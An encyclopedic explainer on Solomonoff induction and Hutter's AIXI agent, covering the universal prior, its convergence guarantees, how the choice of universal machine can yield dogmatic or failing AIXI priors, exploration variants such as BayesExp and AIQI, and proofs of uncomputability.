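# Solomonoff induction and AIXI as ideal reasoners, and their critics

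## How Solomonoff induction and AIXI work

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and averages their predictions. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends it from prediction to action. AIXI is an agent defined to start with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, learn about them from experience, and pick the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either one exactly. Their supporters regard them as exact definitions of ideal prediction and ideal choice, useful for judging methods that computers can run.

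### The problem of the prior

Under Bayes's rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. If one hypothesis gave the data three times the probability that the other did, the odds in its favour triple. But the rule doesn't supply the starting odds. Bad starting odds can take a great deal of evidence to correct, and a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, presents Solomonoff's theory as an ideal way to set the starting probabilities.

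A general method of induction has to cover every hypothesis that might matter, so it needs a common language to write them in. Solomonoff used programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On any one such machine, every computable hypothesis can be written as a string of bits with a definite length. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints them, and it depends to some extent on the choice of machine. A million ones in a row have low complexity because "print 1 a million times" is a short program. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

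This measure can differ a lot from complexity in the everyday sense. In Yudkowsky's example, a very short program generates a library of all possible books, but a program for one particular book needs enough information to pick that book out, which is roughly as much as the book itself contains.

### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose someone feeds the universal machine random input, flipping a fair coin for each bit. What is the chance that the output begins with a given string x? A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the answer is a sum over programs:

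M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

M is Solomonoff's universal prior. Solomonoff explains in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* that a program is "minimal" if removing its last bit means the output no longer begins with x. Without a restriction like this, the sum would count the same coin flips repeatedly. Yudkowsky points out that the programs "0", "1" and "01" would already have a total probability of 1.25.

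After a string x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). The denominator is M(x0) + M(x1) rather than M(x) because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so the two terms add up to less than M(x). This shortfall makes M a semimeasure. M is also lower semicomputable, which means that a computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding terms to the sum as it finds them, and its estimate will approach the true value without ever decreasing.

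Every program in this sum prints one definite string, so it may seem odd that M can cope with chance. In Yudkowsky's dialogue the character who explains the theory admits to not seeing why a mixture of programs that print data should agree with a mixture of programs that print probabilities. A small example makes it clearer. Take the program "copy the rest of the input to the output", and say the instruction costs 2 bits. To print a particular string of n bits, the machine must receive those n bits as further input. The contribution to M is therefore 2^(−2) × 2^(−n), which is a weight of 1/4 times the probability that a fair coin gives to the string. The random input does the work of the coin. The same holds in general. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, move freely between M and the mixture

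ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, probabilistic hypotheses included. The two agree up to a constant factor.

### A coin against a pattern

For example, one hypothesis in the mixture, a fair coin, takes 2 bits to encode, so its weight is 1/4. Another, "alternate 0 and 1", takes 8 bits, so its weight is 1/256. Before any data arrive, the odds between the two are 64 to 1 in favor of the coin.

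The data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The coin hypothesis gives each bit probability 1/2 and the alternation hypothesis gives it probability 1, so every bit doubles the odds in favour of alternation.

| Alternating bits seen | Odds, coin to alternation | Probability that the next bit fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 : 1 | 51% |
| 6 | 1 : 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 : 16 | 97% |
| 20 | 1 : 16,384 | 99.997% |

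The shorter hypothesis starts with a 6-bit advantage, which 6 bits of evidence cancel. The coin hypothesis always keeps some probability. If the eleventh bit broke the pattern, the probability of alternation would fall to zero and the coin hypothesis would immediately become the more probable of the two.

### What the theorems guarantee

The usual way to score such predictions is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the losses over a whole sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The main guarantee then takes two lines. For any hypothesis ν with weight w in the mixture,

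M(x) ≥ w · ν(x), because w · ν(x) is one term of a sum with no negative terms;

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w, taking logarithms of both sides.

So the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of ν by at most −log₂ w, however long the data run. For alternation that is 8 bits. (The two-hypothesis mixture in the table does a little better. With no other programs present, alternation starts with one part in 65 and the total loss comes to about 6 bits, 5 of them in the first six steps.)

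The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, and ν can be any computable method of prediction. Yudkowsky applies it to a human infant, treating the innate wiring of the brain as a program of 75 megabytes. Solomonoff induction loses one bit relative to the infant each time it gives what comes next half the probability the infant would have given, and its total loss over a lifetime cannot exceed 75 megabytes, or about 600 million bits. That is a lot of error by most standards, though a webcam delivers that much raw data in a fraction of a second.

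If the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, M's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the extra log loss at each step, averaged over μ and measured in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared gap between M's probability for the next bit and the true one. The total extra loss is at most k ln 2, where k is the number of bits the machine needs to describe μ. The expected sum of the squared gaps over an infinite sequence is therefore at most ½ k ln 2, or about 0.35k. Since its expected value is finite, the sum itself is finite with probability 1, which requires the gaps to shrink to zero.

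Solomonoff proved this result years after he first published the theory. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he wrote that "few rigorous results are presented". He recounted the later history in a 2003 lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*. Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at his measure of complexity independently in 1965 and then publicised Solomonoff's work in the Soviet Union, where for years it was much better known than in the United States. In 1968 a journal asked Solomonoff to review a paper by David Willis, who had made the system rigorous and shown that the ratio of true to estimated probability tends to one on average, though individual estimates could still be far off. Solomonoff tightened this into the bound on squared errors and published it in 1978.

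The total squared error is finite, so the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, apart from occasional larger errors. Solomonoff often left out this exception, but Rathmanner and Hutter include it and give a strange example. After n ones in a row, the probability that M gives to a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n is a simple number. M therefore gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the bound on total error limits how many such peaks there can be.

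Two further results make the guarantee more useful. The first bounds future errors given the data seen so far. If a sequence repeats a single image with a complexity of about a million bits, the original bound allows about a million bits of loss. Once the image has appeared, the bound on the remaining loss depends only on how hard μ is to describe given the data so far, and "repeat that image" is a very short description. The second result relaxes the assumption that μ is computable, which would exclude, for example, a coin whose bias no program can calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if any computable predictor converges to the truth in such a case (in the sense of expected log loss), M does too.

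### From prediction to AIXI

Unlike a predictor, an agent influences the data it receives, and it has to decide what to do as well as what to expect. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter describes this situation as a repeating cycle in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take after each possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

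Suppose first that the agent knows the environment μ, meaning the probability of every observation and reward after every history. Choosing the best action is then ordinary decision theory. For each available action, the agent averages total reward over the possible observations and rewards, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step until the end. It then takes the action with the highest average. Hutter calls this model AIμ and remarks that there is nothing new in it.

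The new step is to put a universal mixture in place of the unknown μ. An environment is now a program q that reads actions and prints observations and rewards. The probability of receiving the percepts e₁…eₙ (each an observation with its reward) after the actions a₁…aₙ is

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that answer those actions with those percepts.

Programs that conflict with the history drop out of the sum, and this elimination is all the learning there is. AIXI is the agent that follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ:

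V = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi. Hutter's first version had no discounting. It added up rewards as far as a fixed horizon, and Hutter singled out the choice of horizon as the only non-trivial thing the definition left open.

AIXI sometimes acts in order to learn, without a separate instruction to explore, because it plans with the mixture itself. An action that rules out many environments can lead to better choices later, and AIXI includes those later choices in its calculation.

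### What AIXI learns, and what it may never learn

The guarantee for prediction carries over almost unchanged. For any sequence of actions, the mixture gives the percepts at least 2^(−K(μ)) times their true probability, up to a constant factor. Hutter describes the actions as "pure spectators" in the proof. AIXI's predictions therefore converge to the truth along the actions it actually takes, both for the next percept and for the whole discounted future. Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the value the mixture predicts for the policy the agent is following also converges to that policy's true value. Researchers call this on-policy convergence.

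AIXI may not know how well it would do if it acted differently. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and AIXI assigns probability p to the better case. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, pulling left forever is worth 1. Pulling right once, and then staying with whichever lever turns out better, is worth 2p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 1 only if p is greater than 1/3. If p is 0.3, AIXI pulls left forever. Pulling left produces no evidence about the right lever, so p stays at 0.3. AIXI predicts its own rewards perfectly, but if the right lever in fact gives 1, it receives only half the reward available.

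A more patient agent would explore more readily. At γ = 0.9 the threshold falls to 1/11. But for every γ below 1 the threshold is above zero, and the agent never explores if its prior puts p below it.

Hutter acknowledged in 2000 that it was difficult to prove in what sense AIXI is optimal, and offered the convergence of ξ as a strong argument that it is. Later papers made stronger claims. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, able to learn any learnable task. On-policy convergence doesn't establish this, as the lever example shows. By construction, AIXI does have the highest expected reward averaged across all computable environments, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)). How impressive that is depends on how well those weights can be justified.

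### The case for calling them ideals

Solomonoff's own reason was completeness, meaning that M will find any regularity in the data that a program can describe. He knew of no other method of induction with that property. Rathmanner and Hutter quote his 1997 remark that the prior can serve as "a kind of 'Gold standard' for inductive systems" even though nobody can compute it. They compare it with perfect chess. Searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play, and although no machine will ever carry out that search, the programs that beat grandmasters began as approximations to it. They also argue that the theory unites principles that had seemed to compete: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, Ockham's preference for simple explanations, and Bayes's rule for revising their relative weights. They think one can argue that the problem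 of formalising optimal inductive inference is solved.

Writers in the rationalist community, a loose movement around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, later took up the idea. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls the method "a kind of perfect or rational ideal" for predicting sequences. The reason is the log-loss bound. The mixture contains a copy of any computable rival, so no such rival can beat it by more than a fixed amount. The phrase "gold-standard ideal" also appears in the 2021 dialogue, but it is spoken by a character named Blaine. An earlier copy of the dialogue, Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, introduces Blaine as someone who thinks the theory is "the best thing since sliced bread", so the shorter 2015 page is the better guide to Yudkowsky's own view.

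The dialogue adds an argument that an ideal method is useful even if no computer can carry it out. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power. It took another 47 years and many new ideas before a computer beat the world champion, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the machine was supposed to compute. Yudkowsky thinks Solomonoff did the same for inference. The ideal can also clear up smaller confusions. Some astronomers once invoked Ockham's razor against the existence of other galaxies, because they would mean too many stars. If simplicity is measured by program length, the objection fails, because a program doesn't get longer by producing more stars of a kind it already describes.

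Even someone who finds all this attractive can doubt that it singles out M. The dialogue contains a neat argument that everyone must eventually favour short programs. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so only finitely many can have a probability above any given level. But this permits a prior that rises with length for the first billion bits and falls only afterwards. It doesn't lead to 2^(−ℓ), or even to programs as the thing to count. Blaine replies "Well, maybe" when the sceptical character makes much the same objection.

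Solomonoff induction can also predict accurately while favoring a false description of the world. Two programs can describe quite different worlds and print the same observations forever. The data never change the odds between them, so the odds remain as set by the programs' difference in length. If one program is ten bits shorter, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in its favor. The theorems guarantee accurate predictions in such a case, but they give no reason to think that the shorter program describes the observer's actual world.

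## The choice of universal machine, and priors that make AIXI fail

If one program is ten bits shorter than another on one universal machine, the gap may be wider on a different machine, or the other program may be the shorter one. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters for prediction, but it doesn't protect AIXI in the same way. With some machines, AIXI will follow a fixed rule, however foolish, for as long as the rule brings a little reward.

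### What the constant hides

Suppose a universal machine V prints some string from a program of ℓ bits. Another universal machine U can run the same program if it first reads an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. If the interpreter takes c bits, U prints the string from ℓ + c bits. The same works in the other direction, perhaps with an interpreter of a different length. If c is the longer of the two,

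|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every string x.

By the invariance theorem, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string x on two universal machines differ by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on x. If c is 1,000 bits, the difference is at most 1,000 bits even for a string of a billion bits.

The theorem limits the disagreement between two machines only if they are fixed before the string is chosen. If the string is chosen first, the difference between them "can be literally anything", as the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg writes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Markus Müller gave a simple example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, and gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). An altered machine prints s and stops if the first input bit is 0. If the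 first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. The altered machine is also universal, and it gives s a probability above 1/2.

A predictor built on the altered machine would do almost as well as the ordinary one. Every ordinary program is now one bit longer, so the predictor's total log loss on any data is at most 1 bit higher. Once the data depart from s, the special program is ruled out and the two predictors make identical predictions. If the data are fresh coin flips, this happens after two bits on average.

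In general, changing the universal machine increases a predictor's total log loss by at most the length of an interpreter, which can be huge but is always finite. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, predictors on all universal machines also converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. This convergence holds with probability 1, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The philosopher Sven Neth objects that computable approximations of these predictors lose the convergence property.

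### Does the theory support Occam's razor?

The proof of the log-loss bound used no fact about the weights except that they are all above zero. Sterkenburg argues that this undermines a common reading of Solomonoff's theory as an explanation of why simpler hypotheses predict better.

Sterkenburg relies on a theorem that the priors that come from universal machines are exactly the mixtures that come from computable sets of positive weights. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing weights. In the earlier example, the fair coin took 2 bits to encode and the alternating pattern took 8, but another machine could reverse those numbers. Both guarantees would still hold, with a bound of 2 bits for the pattern and 8 for the coin. Generating the machine's random input with a biased coin instead of a fair one also gives the same class of priors, even though a program's weight then no longer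 depends on its length alone. He concludes that the predictors succeed because they include every hypothesis, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

A defender can correctly reply that the bound is smallest for hypotheses with short programs. But this helps only if the truth has a short program on the chosen machine, which is an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so favours simplicity in some language. Advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no content unless it specifies the language. His argument shows that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't give scientists a good reason to prefer simple theories, though it leaves open whether they have other good reasons.

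### Two priors that disable AIXI

The choice of universal machine can determine everything AIXI does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible. Hutter, who invented AIXI, produced these results, the most damaging about it, with Jan Leike, who was then his doctoral student.

The indifference prior applies to an AIXI that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter alter the machine so that the first m bits of every program act as a mask, one bit per step. Where the mask bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before it passes on the agent's choice. Both values of the bit carry equal weight, so each action is as likely to count as a 0 as a 1. Experience doesn't help, because every step has its own mask bit. All policies therefore have the same expected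 reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is unnatural, with no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows beyond m.

The dogmatic prior has neither limitation. Take any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. Then combine the two:

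ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The new mixture is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. (The weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows.)

Let ε be 0.1. The prior weights are then 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ, or odds of 10 to 1. While the agent follows π, each percept has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so no observation can change the odds. The posterior weights stay at 1/1.1 = 0.909 for ν and 0.091 for ξ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has value 1. Let v be the value of continuing with π under ξ.

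| | If ν is true (0.909) | If ξ is true (0.091) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow π | v | v | v |
| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

AIXI follows π whenever v is above 0.1. A single deviation followed by any reward above zero would refute ν, but AIXI deviates only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following π.

AIXI explored more readily when it was more patient in the earlier example with two levers, but patience makes no difference here because the threatened loss lasts forever. Once AIXI expects the left lever to keep giving a reward of 0.5, it pulls left at every discount factor, even if the right lever would give 1. Leike and Hutter also consider a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random.

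By the usual measure, a prior this harmful doesn't need a very strange machine. Running ordinary programs on the rigged machine takes ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ extra bits, which is 4 bits when ε is 0.1, so the rigged mixture predicts almost as well as the ordinary one. Running the rigged machine on the ordinary machine U takes up to K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits plus a constant, roughly enough to describe the machine, the policy and the threshold. A complicated policy makes this bound large, but a simple one such as "always pull left" does not.

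### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average success across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value that policy π obtains in environment ν, and w(ν) is that environment's prior weight. The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, since some environments pay 0 whatever the agent does and others pay 1. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this very sum, provided that the agent and the measure use the same universal machine.

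If AIXI and the intelligence measure use different universal machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter pick a computable policy that scores this badly and give AIXI a dogmatic prior in its favour. The prior can be chosen so that AIXI copies the policy until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible, and so gets nearly the same score. Changing the measure instead is even easier. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.99 on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Similarly, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine whose measure scores it arbitrarily close to the maximum.

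*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen contributors include Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. It calls AIXI optimal only on average, under the universal prior. It also concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice as well as in theory, and suggests training on as much relevant data as possible. The report's upper bound is correct, but each universal machine defines its own scale with its own AIXI at the top, and an agent near the top of one scale may be near the bottom of another. The continuum therefore has a single endpoint only once someone has chosen a machine.

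Pareto optimality seems to avoid this problem because it uses no weights, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rival policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to choose differently after some history h. There is then an environment that replays the percepts of h and gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies receive the same reward up to that point, and π receives more afterwards, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because it needs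 only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments". Every policy has one against each rival, so every policy is Pareto optimal, and Pareto optimality is no evidence that AIXI is any good.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

A predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted, so its mistakes give it evidence against a bad prior. As in the two-lever example, AIXI gets no such evidence about actions it never takes, so it can hold a false belief about them forever.

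Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a result by Laurent Orseau showing that AIXI can fail this way under every universal prior, not just those built from rigged machines. Imagine a world where one action gives a reward of 0.5 at each step and another leads through a stretch of zeros so long that discounting makes any later reward count for almost nothing. If AIXI kept trying the second action forever, it would come to predict rewards near zero from it, while still giving a fixed positive probability to a world in which it could collect 0.5 instead. So at some point it stops trying the second action. But another computable world is identical up to that point, and from then on the second action leads to a reward of 1 forever. In that world AIXI gets half the available value and never discovers the higher reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

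The dogmatic prior is thus an extreme case of AIXI's general tendency to explore too little. A better choice of universal machine can't remove this failure, though it could delay it or confine it to stranger environments.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would agree that Müller's altered machine, with a million random bits built in, is less natural than an ordinary one. Müller tried to express this judgement mathematically. The altered machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one. He therefore considered a random walk among universal machines, in which random input bits turn each machine into another that it can imitate. If the walk spent a stable fraction of its time at each machine, unnatural machines would get small fractions, and the fractions could serve as weights for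 averaging over machines.

No such stable fractions exist. Müller constructed an infinite series of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. The walk can enter this series and never return. He compares the construction to a computer virus.

Müller also found a more general obstacle. Relabelling a universal machine's outputs by a computable rule that pairs strings one to one produces another universal machine, and the two can't be told apart by how machines imitate each other. The same freedom appears in physics when someone encodes the state of a gas as a string and can list either the positions or the velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and the wider conclusion is an argument by analogy, though a strong one. Some restricted families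 of machines do have stable fractions, but someone has to choose the family.

Leike and Hutter consider a more modest test, which accepts a machine only if it and a reference machine can each simulate the other using a short interpreter. They object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Given the figures above, the test also seems too weak, since a simple dogma with a moderate ε might well pass.

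### Adding exploration

Another remedy is to change the agent rather than the prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) mostly acts as AIXI would, but sometimes gathers information for a whole planning horizon, the period after which discounting makes rewards negligible. If that horizon grows slowly enough, the gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero whichever universal machine is chosen. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected gap also shrinks to zero. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture, so the agent would eventually test the threat.

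But the threat might be real. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantees allow this because they compare the agent with the best policy from its present situation. In a trap, where every action gives zero reward forever, any behaviour counts as optimal. A stricter standard is regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy from the beginning. No agent can keep its regret small in every computable environment, because it can't know in advance which actions lead to traps. Leike shows that Thompson sampling's average regret per step approaches zero if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some minor conditions.

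Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add AIQI to the list of agents with such guarantees. AIQI predicts the discounted reward that would follow each available action, without modeling its environment. It usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed small probability it picks at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any tolerance chosen in advance. No deterministic policy, AIXI included, can achieve this for tolerances below 1/4.

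The proof requires that random exploration never stop. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a random choice at one step in a thousand is enough. The proof also requires a "grain of truth", which means AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct account of the rewards its own behaviour will produce. That behaviour depends on the hypotheses, so the condition is circular, though there are known ways to satisfy it. Traps remain a problem because Kim and Lee measure the gap along AIQI's own history. If one action is always available and always fatal, an agent that acts at random once in a thousand steps will eventually take it.

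AIXI's caution looks better by comparison, and its defenders can argue that the results about bad priors are unsurprising. On this view, the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, and an agent that judges exploration too dangerous is right not to explore. They can add that someone could correct AIXI's mistakes by giving it a history that contains the missing evidence. Leike gives this last point some support by showing that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from the history of another policy that explored enough. AIQI has no comparable guarantee. Kim and Lee give a case in which another policy's history leads AIQI to keep choosing poorly, although a better policy could have learned from the same data. The defence is reasonable for an agent with a sensible prior and a competent teacher. But it is hard to reconcile with Hutter's original claim that AIXI needs no specific knowledge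 at the start, because a badly chosen machine gives AIXI false beliefs that it may never test for itself.

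## What it means that neither can be computed

Choosing a universal machine fixes every prediction that Solomonoff induction makes, but no computer, however fast, can calculate those predictions exactly. Every prediction method that a computer can carry out will fail to learn some pattern that a computer can produce.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between two conditions for a universal method of prediction. The method should eventually learn every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method meets both conditions.

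For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. The sequence is built one bit at a time. If the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is above 1/2, the next bit is set to 0. Otherwise it is set to 1. A program can generate this sequence because it only has to run the predictor and compare a number with 1/2.

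The sequence can look simple. After n bits containing k ones, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the recipe makes the first bit 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That returns it to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and the sequence continues to alternate. Laplace's rule does slightly worse than guessing on this sequence. Adding alternation to the predictor's hypotheses would fix this, but the enlarged predictor would still be computable and would have its own diagonal sequence.

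Leike and Hutter (2015) use the same construction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that M is uncomputable. If M were computable, its diagonal sequence would be too, and would have some positive weight w in the mixture. M would then give every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least w. But each new bit at least halves the probability, so after t bits it is at most 2^(−t). If w were 2^(−100), the two bounds would contradict each other at the 101st bit.

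### The escape through semimeasures

In 1964 Solomonoff considered a mixture of only computable probability distributions, and noted that the mixture was not itself computable. The difficulty is that some programs get stuck and stop making predictions, and no program can list exactly the ones that never do. If one could, another program could go through the list and make at least one prediction that differed from each listed program's. This new program would never get stuck either, so it would belong on the list but be missing from it.

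Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's way around this problem rigorous in the early 1970s. The mixture includes programs that get stuck, so it can use a list of all programs, which is easy to produce. The diagonal construction no longer works, because a program designed to contradict a stuck entry never receives the output it needs. Probabilities may then add up to less than one, but the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains members that dominate all the others, and M is one of them.

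M is therefore lower semicomputable, but its predictions are not. A prediction is a ratio of two quantities, and a computer can only approach each of them from below. Suppose the programs found so far give a weight of 0.02 to the data continuing with 0 and the same weight to the data continuing with 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 50%. A longer search finds more programs that continue the data with 0, raising that weight to 0.08, and the estimate falls to 20%. An even longer search raises the weight for 1 to 0.12, and the estimate rises to 60%. The estimates eventually converge, which makes the predictions limit-computable, but no one can tell at any stage how far they are from the limit.

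Sterkenburg has a short proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Suppose one could. Build a sequence by adding ones until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 passes 1/2, then add a 0 and repeat. The estimate must eventually pass 1/2, because M's probability of another 1 approaches 1 as the ones continue. The sequence is computable, so M's predictions should converge to the correct bits. But M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 each time a 0 appears, which happens infinitely often.

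Putnam's argument also applies if we accept all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and look for the best of them. The argument then uses a program that can consult an oracle for the halting problem (the question of which programs eventually stop). Sterkenburg notes that the argument applies at every higher level too.

### How far out of reach AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove that AIXI is also uncomputable for every universal machine. If AIXI were computable, then so would be an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would therefore have a positive weight w in AIXI's prior. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. Once that expectation fell below w, deviating would look better, because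 this environment alone makes a deviation worth at least w. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Choosing an action also raises a difficulty that prediction doesn't. Improving estimates will eventually separate two actions worth 0.6 and 0.5, but if both are worth exactly 0.6, the estimates can keep changing order forever and the choice may never settle. Either action would be equally good, but finding out whether they are tied is hard. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and Leike and Hutter show that such near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit-computable.

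The abstract of their paper states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the theorems are more specific and depend on how the value of a policy is defined. Hutter's 2005 book used a definition that counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which this definition makes the agent choose the smaller reward. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other, which the agent chooses, gives 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under this definition, even near-optimal versions of AIXI are not limit-computable for some universal machines. The newer definition counts every reward received, and the result that near-optimal versions are limit-computable relies on it. For exact AIXI under the newer definition, the 2017 paper proves an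 upper bound one level above limit-computable, but its lower bound leaves open whether AIXI needs that extra level.

| | What a computer can achieve |
|---|---|
| M, the universal prior | Estimates that only rise towards the true value |
| Predictions from M | Estimates that settle, with no known margin of error |
| M without the programs that stop | Not even that, on some universal machines |
| AIXI to within ε, newer definition | A choice that settles, at an unknown time |
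| Best policy in a known computable environment, to within ε | An answer in finite time |

The last row applies when the environment never ends and the discounting is computable. Comparing it with the row above shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. Even near-optimal policies can be uncomputable, since Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which any policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem.

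### What the missing probability means

An agent has to put some value on the possibility that its hypotheses stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give three possible interpretations of the missing probability. It may represent the agent's chance of dying or complete ignorance of what comes next, or it may be merely a defect in the predictors, to be removed by rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

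The choice can change what an agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a 1/2 probability of ending before giving the reward. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking the safe action has a value of 1.

| Reading of the missing probability | Value of always taking the risky action |
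|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible reward of 1 | 4/3 |
| Defect, removed by rescaling | 2 |

Only an agent that treats the missing probability as death prefers the safe action here. Wyeth and Hutter prove that treating it as death and treating it as pessimistic ignorance give every policy the same value if the worst possible reward is 0, as in the usual version of AIXI. With negative rewards the two interpretations differ again, and an agent that values death at 0 may seek it.

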